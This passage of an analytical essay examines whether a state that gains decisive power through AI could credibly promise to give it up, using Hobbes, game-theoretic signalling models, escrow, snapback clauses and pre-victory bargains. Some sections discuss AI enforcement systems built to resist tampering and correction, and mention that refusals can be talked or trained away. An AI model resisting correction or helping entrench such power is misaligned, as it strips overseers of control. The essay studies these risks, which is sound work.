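The danger that justified the hegemony may also never clearly end. If AI speeds up research, a hegemon that has just learned to block engineered viruses could face self-copying machines the following year. Ten years without a catastrophe could mean that the danger has passed or that the hegemon is holding it back, and the hegemon might have to give up power to find out which.

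A ruler who only wants to stay in power for life might still build a permanent regime. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI could compress many years' worth of wars and upheavals into a single year. A ruler would then need a regime far more stable than any in history to remain in power until old age. Once the necessary inspectors and loyal machines were in place, the ruler might be able to make the regime last ten times as long with few additional resources.

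Meanwhile, the people who should take over may lose the ability to govern. Egyptian ministers under British rule had little chance to learn their jobs. Under an AI hegemon, officials might keep their jobs but do little except approve what AI systems propose. An official who has never drafted a budget can ask sensible questions about one, but she may not be able to write one in a crisis. Nobody would notice this while the systems worked well. After thirty years, a hegemon could honestly conclude that returning power would be reckless. Other governments could prevent this loss of skill by continuing to do some of the work themselves, even when it seemed wasteful, much as navies teach officers to navigate by the stars in case satellite positioning fails.

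### The night watchman

Another way to avoid a permanent human ruler is to have an AI system keep the peace until people have had time to decide what they want. Eric Neyman (2025) proposes this in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, and a night-watchman state only protects people from violence, theft and the like. Neyman's watchman would stop invasions, large terrorist attacks and the building of rival superintelligences, and leave most other matters to governments. It would also stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early. Neyman compares such claims to a treaty in 1700 that gave England the rest of the Milky Way in exchange for Canada. The major powers could retire the watchman only by consensus.

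Neyman expects this to lock in almost nothing, because the watchman's role is so limited. Some commenters on the proposal disagree. One pointed out that war is today's last resort when talks fail, so if the watchman forbids war, its designers must decide in advance who gets what when there is no deal. That may be manageable for land and factories, which already have owners, but nobody owns space. Another asked what the watchman would do if a government started killing a regional minority and the minority tried to secede.

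The critics are probably right that keeping the peace decides a lot. Egypt's uprising in 1919 and SWAPO's war in Namibia both broke the peace. A watchman built in 1900 would have had to either allow such revolts or protect the empires from them. Neyman concedes part of this. He thinks China might insist on an exception for Taiwan, and he warns that rules naming the United States and China could preserve their special role long after they stop being important. Hanson similarly worries that any central power strong enough to hold back competition while humanity reflects could itself end up fixing everyone's values.

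### Would secure power make rulers kinder?

Some people are more hopeful and think permanent power would make most of its holders kinder. They argue that past tyrants were cruel largely because they were afraid. A king who lost his throne might be killed, so he attacked potential rivals first. Tyrants were also badly informed. In 1959 a Soviet regional party chief promised to triple meat production and had so many animals slaughtered that output collapsed. A ruler with no rivals and an honest AI adviser would have neither problem. AI might also make him so rich that it would cost him almost nothing to make everyone else rich, and he would have centuries to listen to his critics.

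Augustus fits this view fairly well. When he was young, he and his allies had hundreds of leading Romans killed. He was much milder once he had beaten his rivals, but he kept power until he died.

The people who win a struggle for world power would not be a random sample of humanity, and even a small chance that the winner is an immortal sadist is a serious risk. A ruler can also order an AI adviser to flatter him. Cotton-Barratt expects great power to damage a ruler's judgment, partly through stress and flattery and partly because nobody is left to hold him to ordinary standards. There is no direct evidence either way, because nobody has held power this secure.

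If the hopeful view is right and the ruler is kind, a broken pledge would do less harm, so a hegemony could be worth having even if a handover were less likely. But kindness would not make the ruler more likely to step down, because a contented ruler with grateful subjects has less reason to leave than a hated one. Their gratitude would also be little evidence that he ruled well if he had designed them to feel it.

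### If nobody can get that far ahead

All of this matters much less if no country can gain a decisive strategic advantage. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the Stanford political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI would give anyone such an advantage over a state with nuclear weapons. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. The United States has not even been able to pressure it into stopping its weapons programme.

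To get around this, the leader in AI would need either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time without a full rehearsal, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent planner could reliably estimate the chance of success. The target could also respond by using decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or smuggling small bombs into the attacker's country in advance. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the nuclear powers could move their missile submarines into lakes such as Superior and Baikal. New weapons would also take time to deploy, since even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories to build it and officers who agree on how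 to use it.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that Fearon seems to discount superintelligence because it is hard to conceive of. A threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. They compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon's argument is convincing for AI that is somewhat better than people at finding submarines and planning attacks, but much less convincing for AI that might use a method no person has thought of. He accepts that deterrence would fail if AI could control the minds of officers or leaders, but he considers such control fanciful.

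A lead might also be too short to use. Rendall and colleagues report that some researchers expect espionage to wipe out any advantage quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. It attributed the small gap to Chinese talent, loopholes in the controls on chip exports, and distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a better one. The gap could widen, because Huawei is projected to produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, according to an analysis that Anthropic cites.

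How much a lead of a few months matters depends on the speed of progress. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At that rate, a six-month lead would be equivalent to a five-year lead at the ordinary pace. That is a long lead, but the United States had a four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb and never used it to disarm the Soviet Union.

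If the sceptics are right, a handover pledge is easier to believe, because rivals could still threaten the leader or catch up with it. But the leader would also be less able to stop dangerous AI development, which was its reason for taking power. If it could not force Russia or China to close a data centre, it would need their agreement, and it might as well have sought a treaty from the start.

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, however, and Fearon expects AI to make armies more effective against such opponents. A leader in AI might therefore dominate most of the world and leave a few nuclear powers alone. Its pledge to step down would still matter a great deal to the countries it dominated, but it would be harder to enforce because the leader would also have nuclear weapons, and nobody could safely invade it.

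A regime can also entrench itself without ruling the world. MacAskill thinks a single country could use AI to keep its constitution unchanged indefinitely, and that two countries could bind each other with a treaty that AI systems enforce. A world with no hegemon might then contain several permanent governments, each safe from the others.

Governments' belief in a decisive advantage can be dangerous even if such an advantage is impossible. Rendall and colleagues warn that states afraid of a first strike may be quick to attack in a crisis, and that a government might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining such an advantage. A country that announced a temporary hegemony would therefore need its rivals to believe its handover pledge before it had the power to break it.

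## What could make an AI hegemon's promise believable

In *Of Civil Laws*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that a ruler with nobody above him cannot bind himself. He wrote that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound", because whoever can bind can also release. In his view, a sovereign who can repeal any law is not really subject to any, since he can free himself whenever he likes.

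If an AI hegemon passed a law in 2030 requiring itself to step down in 2040, it could repeal the law in 2039. Its pledge would be believable only if it were backed by something the hegemon could not undo, such as a penalty controlled by others or a device that made it impossible to stay in power. People have proposed both, but either would have to work against a hegemon that had grown far stronger since making the pledge.

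### A promise not to destroy a rival

The fullest study of these methods deals with a narrower promise. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning use a decisive strategic advantage to end their existence as independent states. The promise would mainly protect the United States, because a country that expects the Americans to trample it may attack first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a nuclear power might bomb or hack American data centres and chip factories before the AI was ready, gambling that the war would stay limited.

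Patell and Guest describe two obstacles. The power shift problem is that a country's behavior now may be a poor guide to how it would behave with far more power, and a penalty that looks large now may look trivial then. The type shift problem is that the country's intentions may change. Elections bring in new leaders, and current leaders may develop new ambitions once domination is within reach. No official has ever held this much power, so rivals may assume the worst.

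Governments usually try to overcome distrust with costly signals, which are actions too costly for a bluffer to take. The political scientist Kai Quek sorts these signals into four kinds, according to when the state incurs the cost and whether its later behaviour changes that cost.

| Signal | When does the state pay? | Does keeping the promise save it money? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, because only a promise-breaker pays | A public vow that voters and allies would punish it for breaking |
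| Sunk cost | At once | No | Paying for research on AI that obeys its rules |
| Installment cost | Later, perhaps every year | No | Paying for foreign inspectors |
| Reducible cost | At once | Yes, because it gets some or all of the money back | A deposit that it loses if it breaks its word |

### Why an aggressive state would copy the signals

The appendices to *Demonstrating Restraint* contain a simple model of this situation. The leader in AI is either restrained, meaning it gains nothing from trampling its rival, or aggressive. The rival can't tell which. The leader sends a signal that lowers its own payoff by m. The rival then either attacks, which lowers each side's payoff by c, or waits. If it waits, the leader becomes dominant and decides whether to trample it. Trampling raises an aggressive leader's payoff by V_D and lowers the rival's by V_B, which is more than c. If the leader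 holds back, both sides end with zero.

Suppose each side loses 2 in a war, and an aggressive leader that tramples its rival gains 5 while the rival loses 20. If the leader reveals that it is aggressive, the rival attacks and the leader loses 2. If it makes the same public vow as a restrained leader, the rival waits, and the leader can decide later whether to keep its word. It then gets at least zero, so it always makes the vow.

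A restrained leader can't solve this problem by taking on a larger sunk cost. To deter an aggressive leader, the sunk cost would have to exceed 7, the sum of the 5 that the aggressive leader hopes to gain and the 2 it would lose in a war. But a restrained leader would rather fight the war and lose 2 than give up 7. Aggressive leaders want to avoid an early war even more than restrained ones do, because they expect to gain more later. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the state owes them whether or not it keeps its promise.

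Tying hands and reducible costs don't reveal the leader's character either, because both types still send the signal. But they can make an aggressive leader behave well. It will keep its word if the penalty, m, is at least as large as the gain, V_D (V_D ≤ m). With a penalty of 6, trampling would leave it with −1, so it would hold back and get zero. An aggressive leader would refuse to sign such a promise only if it feared leaving its advantage unused more than it feared a war.

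The model's treatment of changing intentions is less convincing. If a restrained leader has a chance p of turning aggressive, the rival should wait only if p ≤ c/V_B, which in this example is 2/20, or 10 per cent. If the chance of turning aggressive is 3 per cent each year, the cumulative chance passes that limit in the fourth year. Patell and Guest say this could break the tying-hands bargain, but by their own condition, a penalty large enough to restrain an aggressive leader would also restrain one that became aggressive later. Changing intentions are a problem when the promise rests on the leader's good character, or when new leaders value domination more than anyone expected when setting the penalty.

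In practice, states bind themselves mostly through public promises. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival if they gained from it, and foreign governments have little leverage over a country that no longer needs them. Patell and Guest would therefore give Congress more say over any first strike. Such a law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so similar wording might not cover an attack by machines, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

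### How large the stake must be

The condition V_D ≤ m also applies to a handover if the gain from trampling is replaced by the gain from staying in power. Suppose a hegemon deposits $2 trillion abroad and will lose the money if it stays past the handover date. If staying is worth $1 trillion, it will leave. But if AI has made its economy grow so fast that staying is worth $10 trillion, the deposit covers only a fifth of the gain, and the hegemon will stay. Even if the value of staying started at $1 trillion and grew by only 30 per cent a year, it would exceed the deposit in the third year.

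The hegemon must also expect to lose its deposit if it breaks its promise. If it has a 60 per cent chance of recovering a $2 trillion deposit by force or fraud, the deposit deters it no more than a certain loss of $0.8 trillion would. As an AI hegemon grew stronger, its gain from staying in power would therefore rise while its expected penalty fell.

*Demonstrating Restraint* suggests increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. The first idea is better, although it requires the hegemon to keep handing over wealth after it has become strong enough to refuse. The second is weaker because a government tempted to rule the world would probably accept losing even the original US Constitution, much as Americans would hate to lose it.

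### A promise to leave is harder to back

Patell and Guest's restrained leader loses nothing by keeping its word, because it never wanted to harm anyone. But a hegemon that steps down gives up its protection against everyone else, even if it too never wanted to harm them. The penalty for staying therefore has to outweigh its fear of losing that protection as well as its greed. A departing hegemon would reasonably want its successors to promise not to put its leaders on trial or seize its data centres, but they would have the same difficulty making that promise believable.

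A country breaks a promise not to attack by a particular act, such as a missile launch, which other countries may be able to detect, whereas a hegemon breaks a promise to leave by doing nothing. If that promise has no date, the hegemon might never clearly break it, just as Britain never clearly broke its promise to leave Egypt.

Patell and Guest are fairly hopeful about restraint because rivals will be uncertain. Rivals may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one against them, so a little reassurance may be enough to prevent a war. They may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case a promise of restraint has to last only until then. This uncertainty helps a handover pledge much less, because the pledge has to be kept only if somebody has become a hegemon, and an effective hegemon stops the others from catching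 up.

### Taking the choice away

Because penalties may be too small, Patell and Guest also consider foreclosure guarantees, steps a state takes now to make it very hard or impossible to break its promise later. One such step is to build AI that refuses to help break the promise. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, the document that describes how an AI system should behave, and train the system to follow it. For a handover, they could train the AI systems that police the world to refuse the hegemon's orders after a certain date.

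Developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably. Users often talk AI systems into doing things their developers have forbidden, and anyone who has a model's weights, as the hegemon would, can cheaply train the refusals away. An AI system that won't design weapons might still do research in physics or biology that people then use to design them, and banning all such research would make it much less useful. The hegemon would also need its AI to close dangerous data centres in other countries, so the rule about sovereignty would have to include an exception for danger, which a hegemon that wanted to stay in power would use.

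Another idea is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps its promise. Escrow is hard to apply to a promise never to attack, because the state could wait until it got its deposit back and then attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* therefore suggests keeping a large number of the state's AI chips abroad indefinitely. The state could use them remotely, and the host country could seize or destroy them if the state broke its promise.

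Escrow suits a handover better in this respect, since the third party can return the deposit when the ruler has gone. But an aggressive hegemon might take the deposit back. The host could reduce this risk by preparing to destroy the chips at the first sign of trouble, so that the hegemon would have to surprise the host and its other victims at the same time. The deposit could also matter less to the hegemon over time. If the hegemon starts with half its chips abroad and then increases the number at home tenfold, the chips abroad make up only 9 per cent of the total.

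Active shields, which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1986, are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. They would have to make up most of their owner's arsenal, because a government with ordinary weapons in reserve could use those instead. They would also have to detect attacks correctly. Their owner might fake an attack to unlock them, while an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. Each side would have a reason to argue for rules that it secretly knew how to cheat. A missile that disables itself over a certain country is easier to design, because it only has to detect its own location.

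Defensive weapons would reassure a country that feared an invasion, but they might make a hegemony harder to end. An entrenched hegemon doesn't have to attack anyone to stay in power, and if its defenses worked well, no other country could force it out.

Automatic degradation would lock or destroy some of a country's own assets if it broke its promise, for example by cutting the power to its military data centres after a first strike. Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Under its "snapback" rule, if a party to the agreement accused Iran of a serious breach, the old United Nations sanctions would return after a set period unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in 2025, and the sanctions came back over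 Russian and Chinese objections. But Iran was much weaker than the countries that wanted to punish it.

The hegemon's enforcement systems could be designed to stop working on a fixed date unless other countries voted to extend them. The hegemon would then lose power by default, whereas Augustus and Guinea-Bissau's junta could extend their own terms. This is probably the most promising of the stronger devices for ending a hegemony. However, a rival could fake the signal that triggers the shutdown, or the date could arrive while the threat from AI was still real. A manual override would guard against both dangers, but whoever controlled it could also use it to keep the hegemon in power.

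### Checking, and checking the successors

These devices can reassure only those who can check that they work. Patell and Guest say other countries must be confident both that the AI systems they know about will behave as promised and that there are no powerful systems they don't know about. To check the first, they would have to examine the systems closely enough to learn how to build them, which the owner will want to prevent. To check the second, they might have to track most of the computing power in the country, since one hidden data centre could be enough to train a system without the safeguards.

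Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about checking that nobody is building superintelligence. They think most states would prefer not to race if they could be sure others weren't racing, and that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial AI. The second claim is doubtful, because the American companies trying to build AI that is better than people at almost everything also sell AI to the public and to the Pentagon. An inspector could not learn much from seeing that a data centre was serving customers. A hegemony would be even harder to check, because the hegemon would be allowed to have powerful AI and inspectors would have to establish what it was for.

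Even a perfect inspection could soon be out of date. AI systems help to build their successors, so a system that refuses to keep a hegemon in power might help to design one that doesn't refuse. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers a rule under which each system helps to build the next only if the next has the same guarantee. The rule would have to work very reliably. If each generation has a 95 per cent chance of passing on the guarantee, the chance that it survives ten generations is only about 60 per cent. At 99 per cent, it is about 90 per cent.

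Such a rule would also be dangerous if the guarantee contained a mistake, because it would work only if nobody could correct the AI system's goals. Researchers want to be able to correct those goals when they turn out to be wrong.

### Bargains before the winner is known

Countries could also reach an agreement before they know who will be the hegemon. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having all of them. Each could therefore promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it won. Once one side has won, it no longer has a reason to make that promise. They make the same point about domestic politics. Almost all Americans would now agree that no small group should be able to seize the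 government, but as it becomes clear who might be in such a group, those people will start to resist restrictions on it.

In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Moorhouse gives an example in which two powers have even chances of winning 10,000 units of resources, and the loser is left with 1. He assumes that each tenfold increase is worth the same to them, so going from 1 to 10 units is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The winner ends up four tenfold increases above the loser, so an even chance of winning is worth as much as two certain increases, or 100 units. If the two powers agree to split the resources equally, each gets 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

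The favourite becomes less willing to share as its chances improve. On the same assumptions, a country with an 80 per cent chance of winning should accept any guaranteed share above about 16 per cent. At 95 per cent the minimum rises to about 63 per cent, and at 99 per cent to about 91 per cent. Aschenbrenner would have the United States offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win, which by this reasoning is when it would have least to gain from one.

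These gains depend on both governments disliking risk. A government that valued every unit of resources equally would be almost indifferent between getting half of them and an even chance of getting them all, and a leader who wanted his ideology to rule the whole world might prefer the gamble. Weaker countries could also give up too much. Forethought points out that when Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in the national wealth in the 1990s, most sold them almost immediately for trivial sums. A small country that doesn't understand what superintelligence could be worth might likewise sell its future influence for too little.

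An early bargain gives both sides a reason to make the promise, but the winner will still have a reason to break it later. Moorhouse therefore looks at several ways to enforce the promise.

- The two powers could grow at the same pace, so that each could always punish the other. This would work only if neither could secretly develop something that gave it a sudden victory. It would also prevent a hegemony instead of ending one.
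- They could agree on terms for 20 years and then renegotiate, much as the 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years. But whoever had become stronger would get better terms, and both might start racing as the date approached.
- Each could give control of some of its weapons to AI that was certain to retaliate against a breach, or could install AI that would damage its own country if it cheated. Each would still need to check that the other's system did what its owner said.
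- They could jointly build an impartial army run by AI and stronger than either of them. Human armies of this kind have been unworkable because everyone would try to capture them. Moorhouse thinks AI designed by both sides might be impossible to tamper with.

He is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not. Of the four, only the joint army could discipline a country that had already become dominant, and other countries would then have to live under that army.

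### Keeping the weaker side in the game

Stafford and Trager (2022) ask in *The IAEA Solution* how a weaker country can keep some power to punish the leader. In their model, two states are trying to develop a transformative AI system. Research brings useful discoveries along the way but also causes accidents that harm both states. They can avoid a race if the laggard stops its research and the leader shares an older discovery with the laggard each time it makes a new one. This keeps the gap between them the same. If either side cheats, the race resumes.

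The leader could offer money instead of technology, but that agreement often fails. While the laggard collects its payments, the leader gets further ahead and has less reason to fear a race, until it can stop paying without consequences. The laggard can foresee this and would do better to start racing shortly before then, while it still has a chance. The leader can foresee that too, so it would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier date, so the agreement fails from the first day. Sharing technology avoids this because the laggard always remains close enough to race.

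In one of Stafford and Trager's worked examples, the two sides cooperate only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to win, and with a gap of three or more, the leader no longer thinks it worthwhile to share with the laggard. Higher stakes can make cooperation easier, because the leader has more to lose if the laggard overtakes it. When Stafford and Trager made losing the race less harmful in this example, the leader was unwilling to share at any gap.

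In the paper's model, an agreement can also survive when one side can't monitor the other. If the leader can hide its discoveries, for example, it can share one at fixed intervals, so the laggard only has to check that each one arrives. This works for some parameter values but not others.

One real-world example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to build any in return for help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build a bomb but only nine have done so, although alliances also explain some of this restraint. Historians disagree about how far the United States intended such a trade, and some studies find that countries that receive civilian help are more likely to seek weapons. The treaty also commits the five recognized nuclear powers to disarm eventually, but it sets no date, and all five still have their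 weapons.

That part of the treaty resembles a handover pledge much more than the trade in technology does. The model has a similar gap, because it ends when somebody develops transformative AI, and the leader keeps that last discovery for itself. Stafford and Trager therefore show how a laggard can get a fair deal before a hegemony forms, but not how it could make the winner give up power afterward.

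Their main idea could still help if countries applied it during the hegemony. Other countries could keep their own chips, researchers and slightly older AI models, so that they could resume development if the hegemon overstayed. The hegemon would object that it had taken power to stop such development. As a compromise, it could leave others able to catch up in a couple of years but not in a couple of weeks. It would then have time to stop a reckless project and still have a reason to leave. The right gap would be hard to find if AI were improving quickly, and the gap would change unless the hegemon kept sharing its advances.

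### The lock works both ways

Suppose engineers built an enforcement system that the hegemon could not switch off, deceive or replace. The system could make the hegemon give up power on the promised day and stop it from ever retaking it. Hobbes's objection would no longer apply, because the sovereign could no longer release itself from its promise.

But if the strongest government in the world can't undo a system, nobody can, and its builders could just as easily instruct it to keep the hegemon in power. A system built for that purpose would need the same resistance to tampering, control over successor systems and ability to find hidden data centres. Patell and Guest similarly warn that technology for locking in respect for sovereignty could also lock in badly chosen or malicious principles. Research that made a permanent handover enforceable would therefore make permanent rule easier to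 enforce as well.

A device that disabled the hegemon's weapons on a set date, such as in 2040, would be less ambitious and safer. The weapons could not keep the hegemon in power after that date, and the device would have to resist tampering for only a few years. However, the hegemon could spend those years building replacements. To prevent that, somebody would have to inspect its factories and be strong enough to close them for as long as it might want to return to power, which would give the inspector much of the power that the handover was supposed to end.

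Other countries would therefore have to help write the enforcement system's instructions while the hegemon still needed their consent. They would know less about advanced AI at that point than at any later time, and if the system worked as intended, they could not correct their mistakes.
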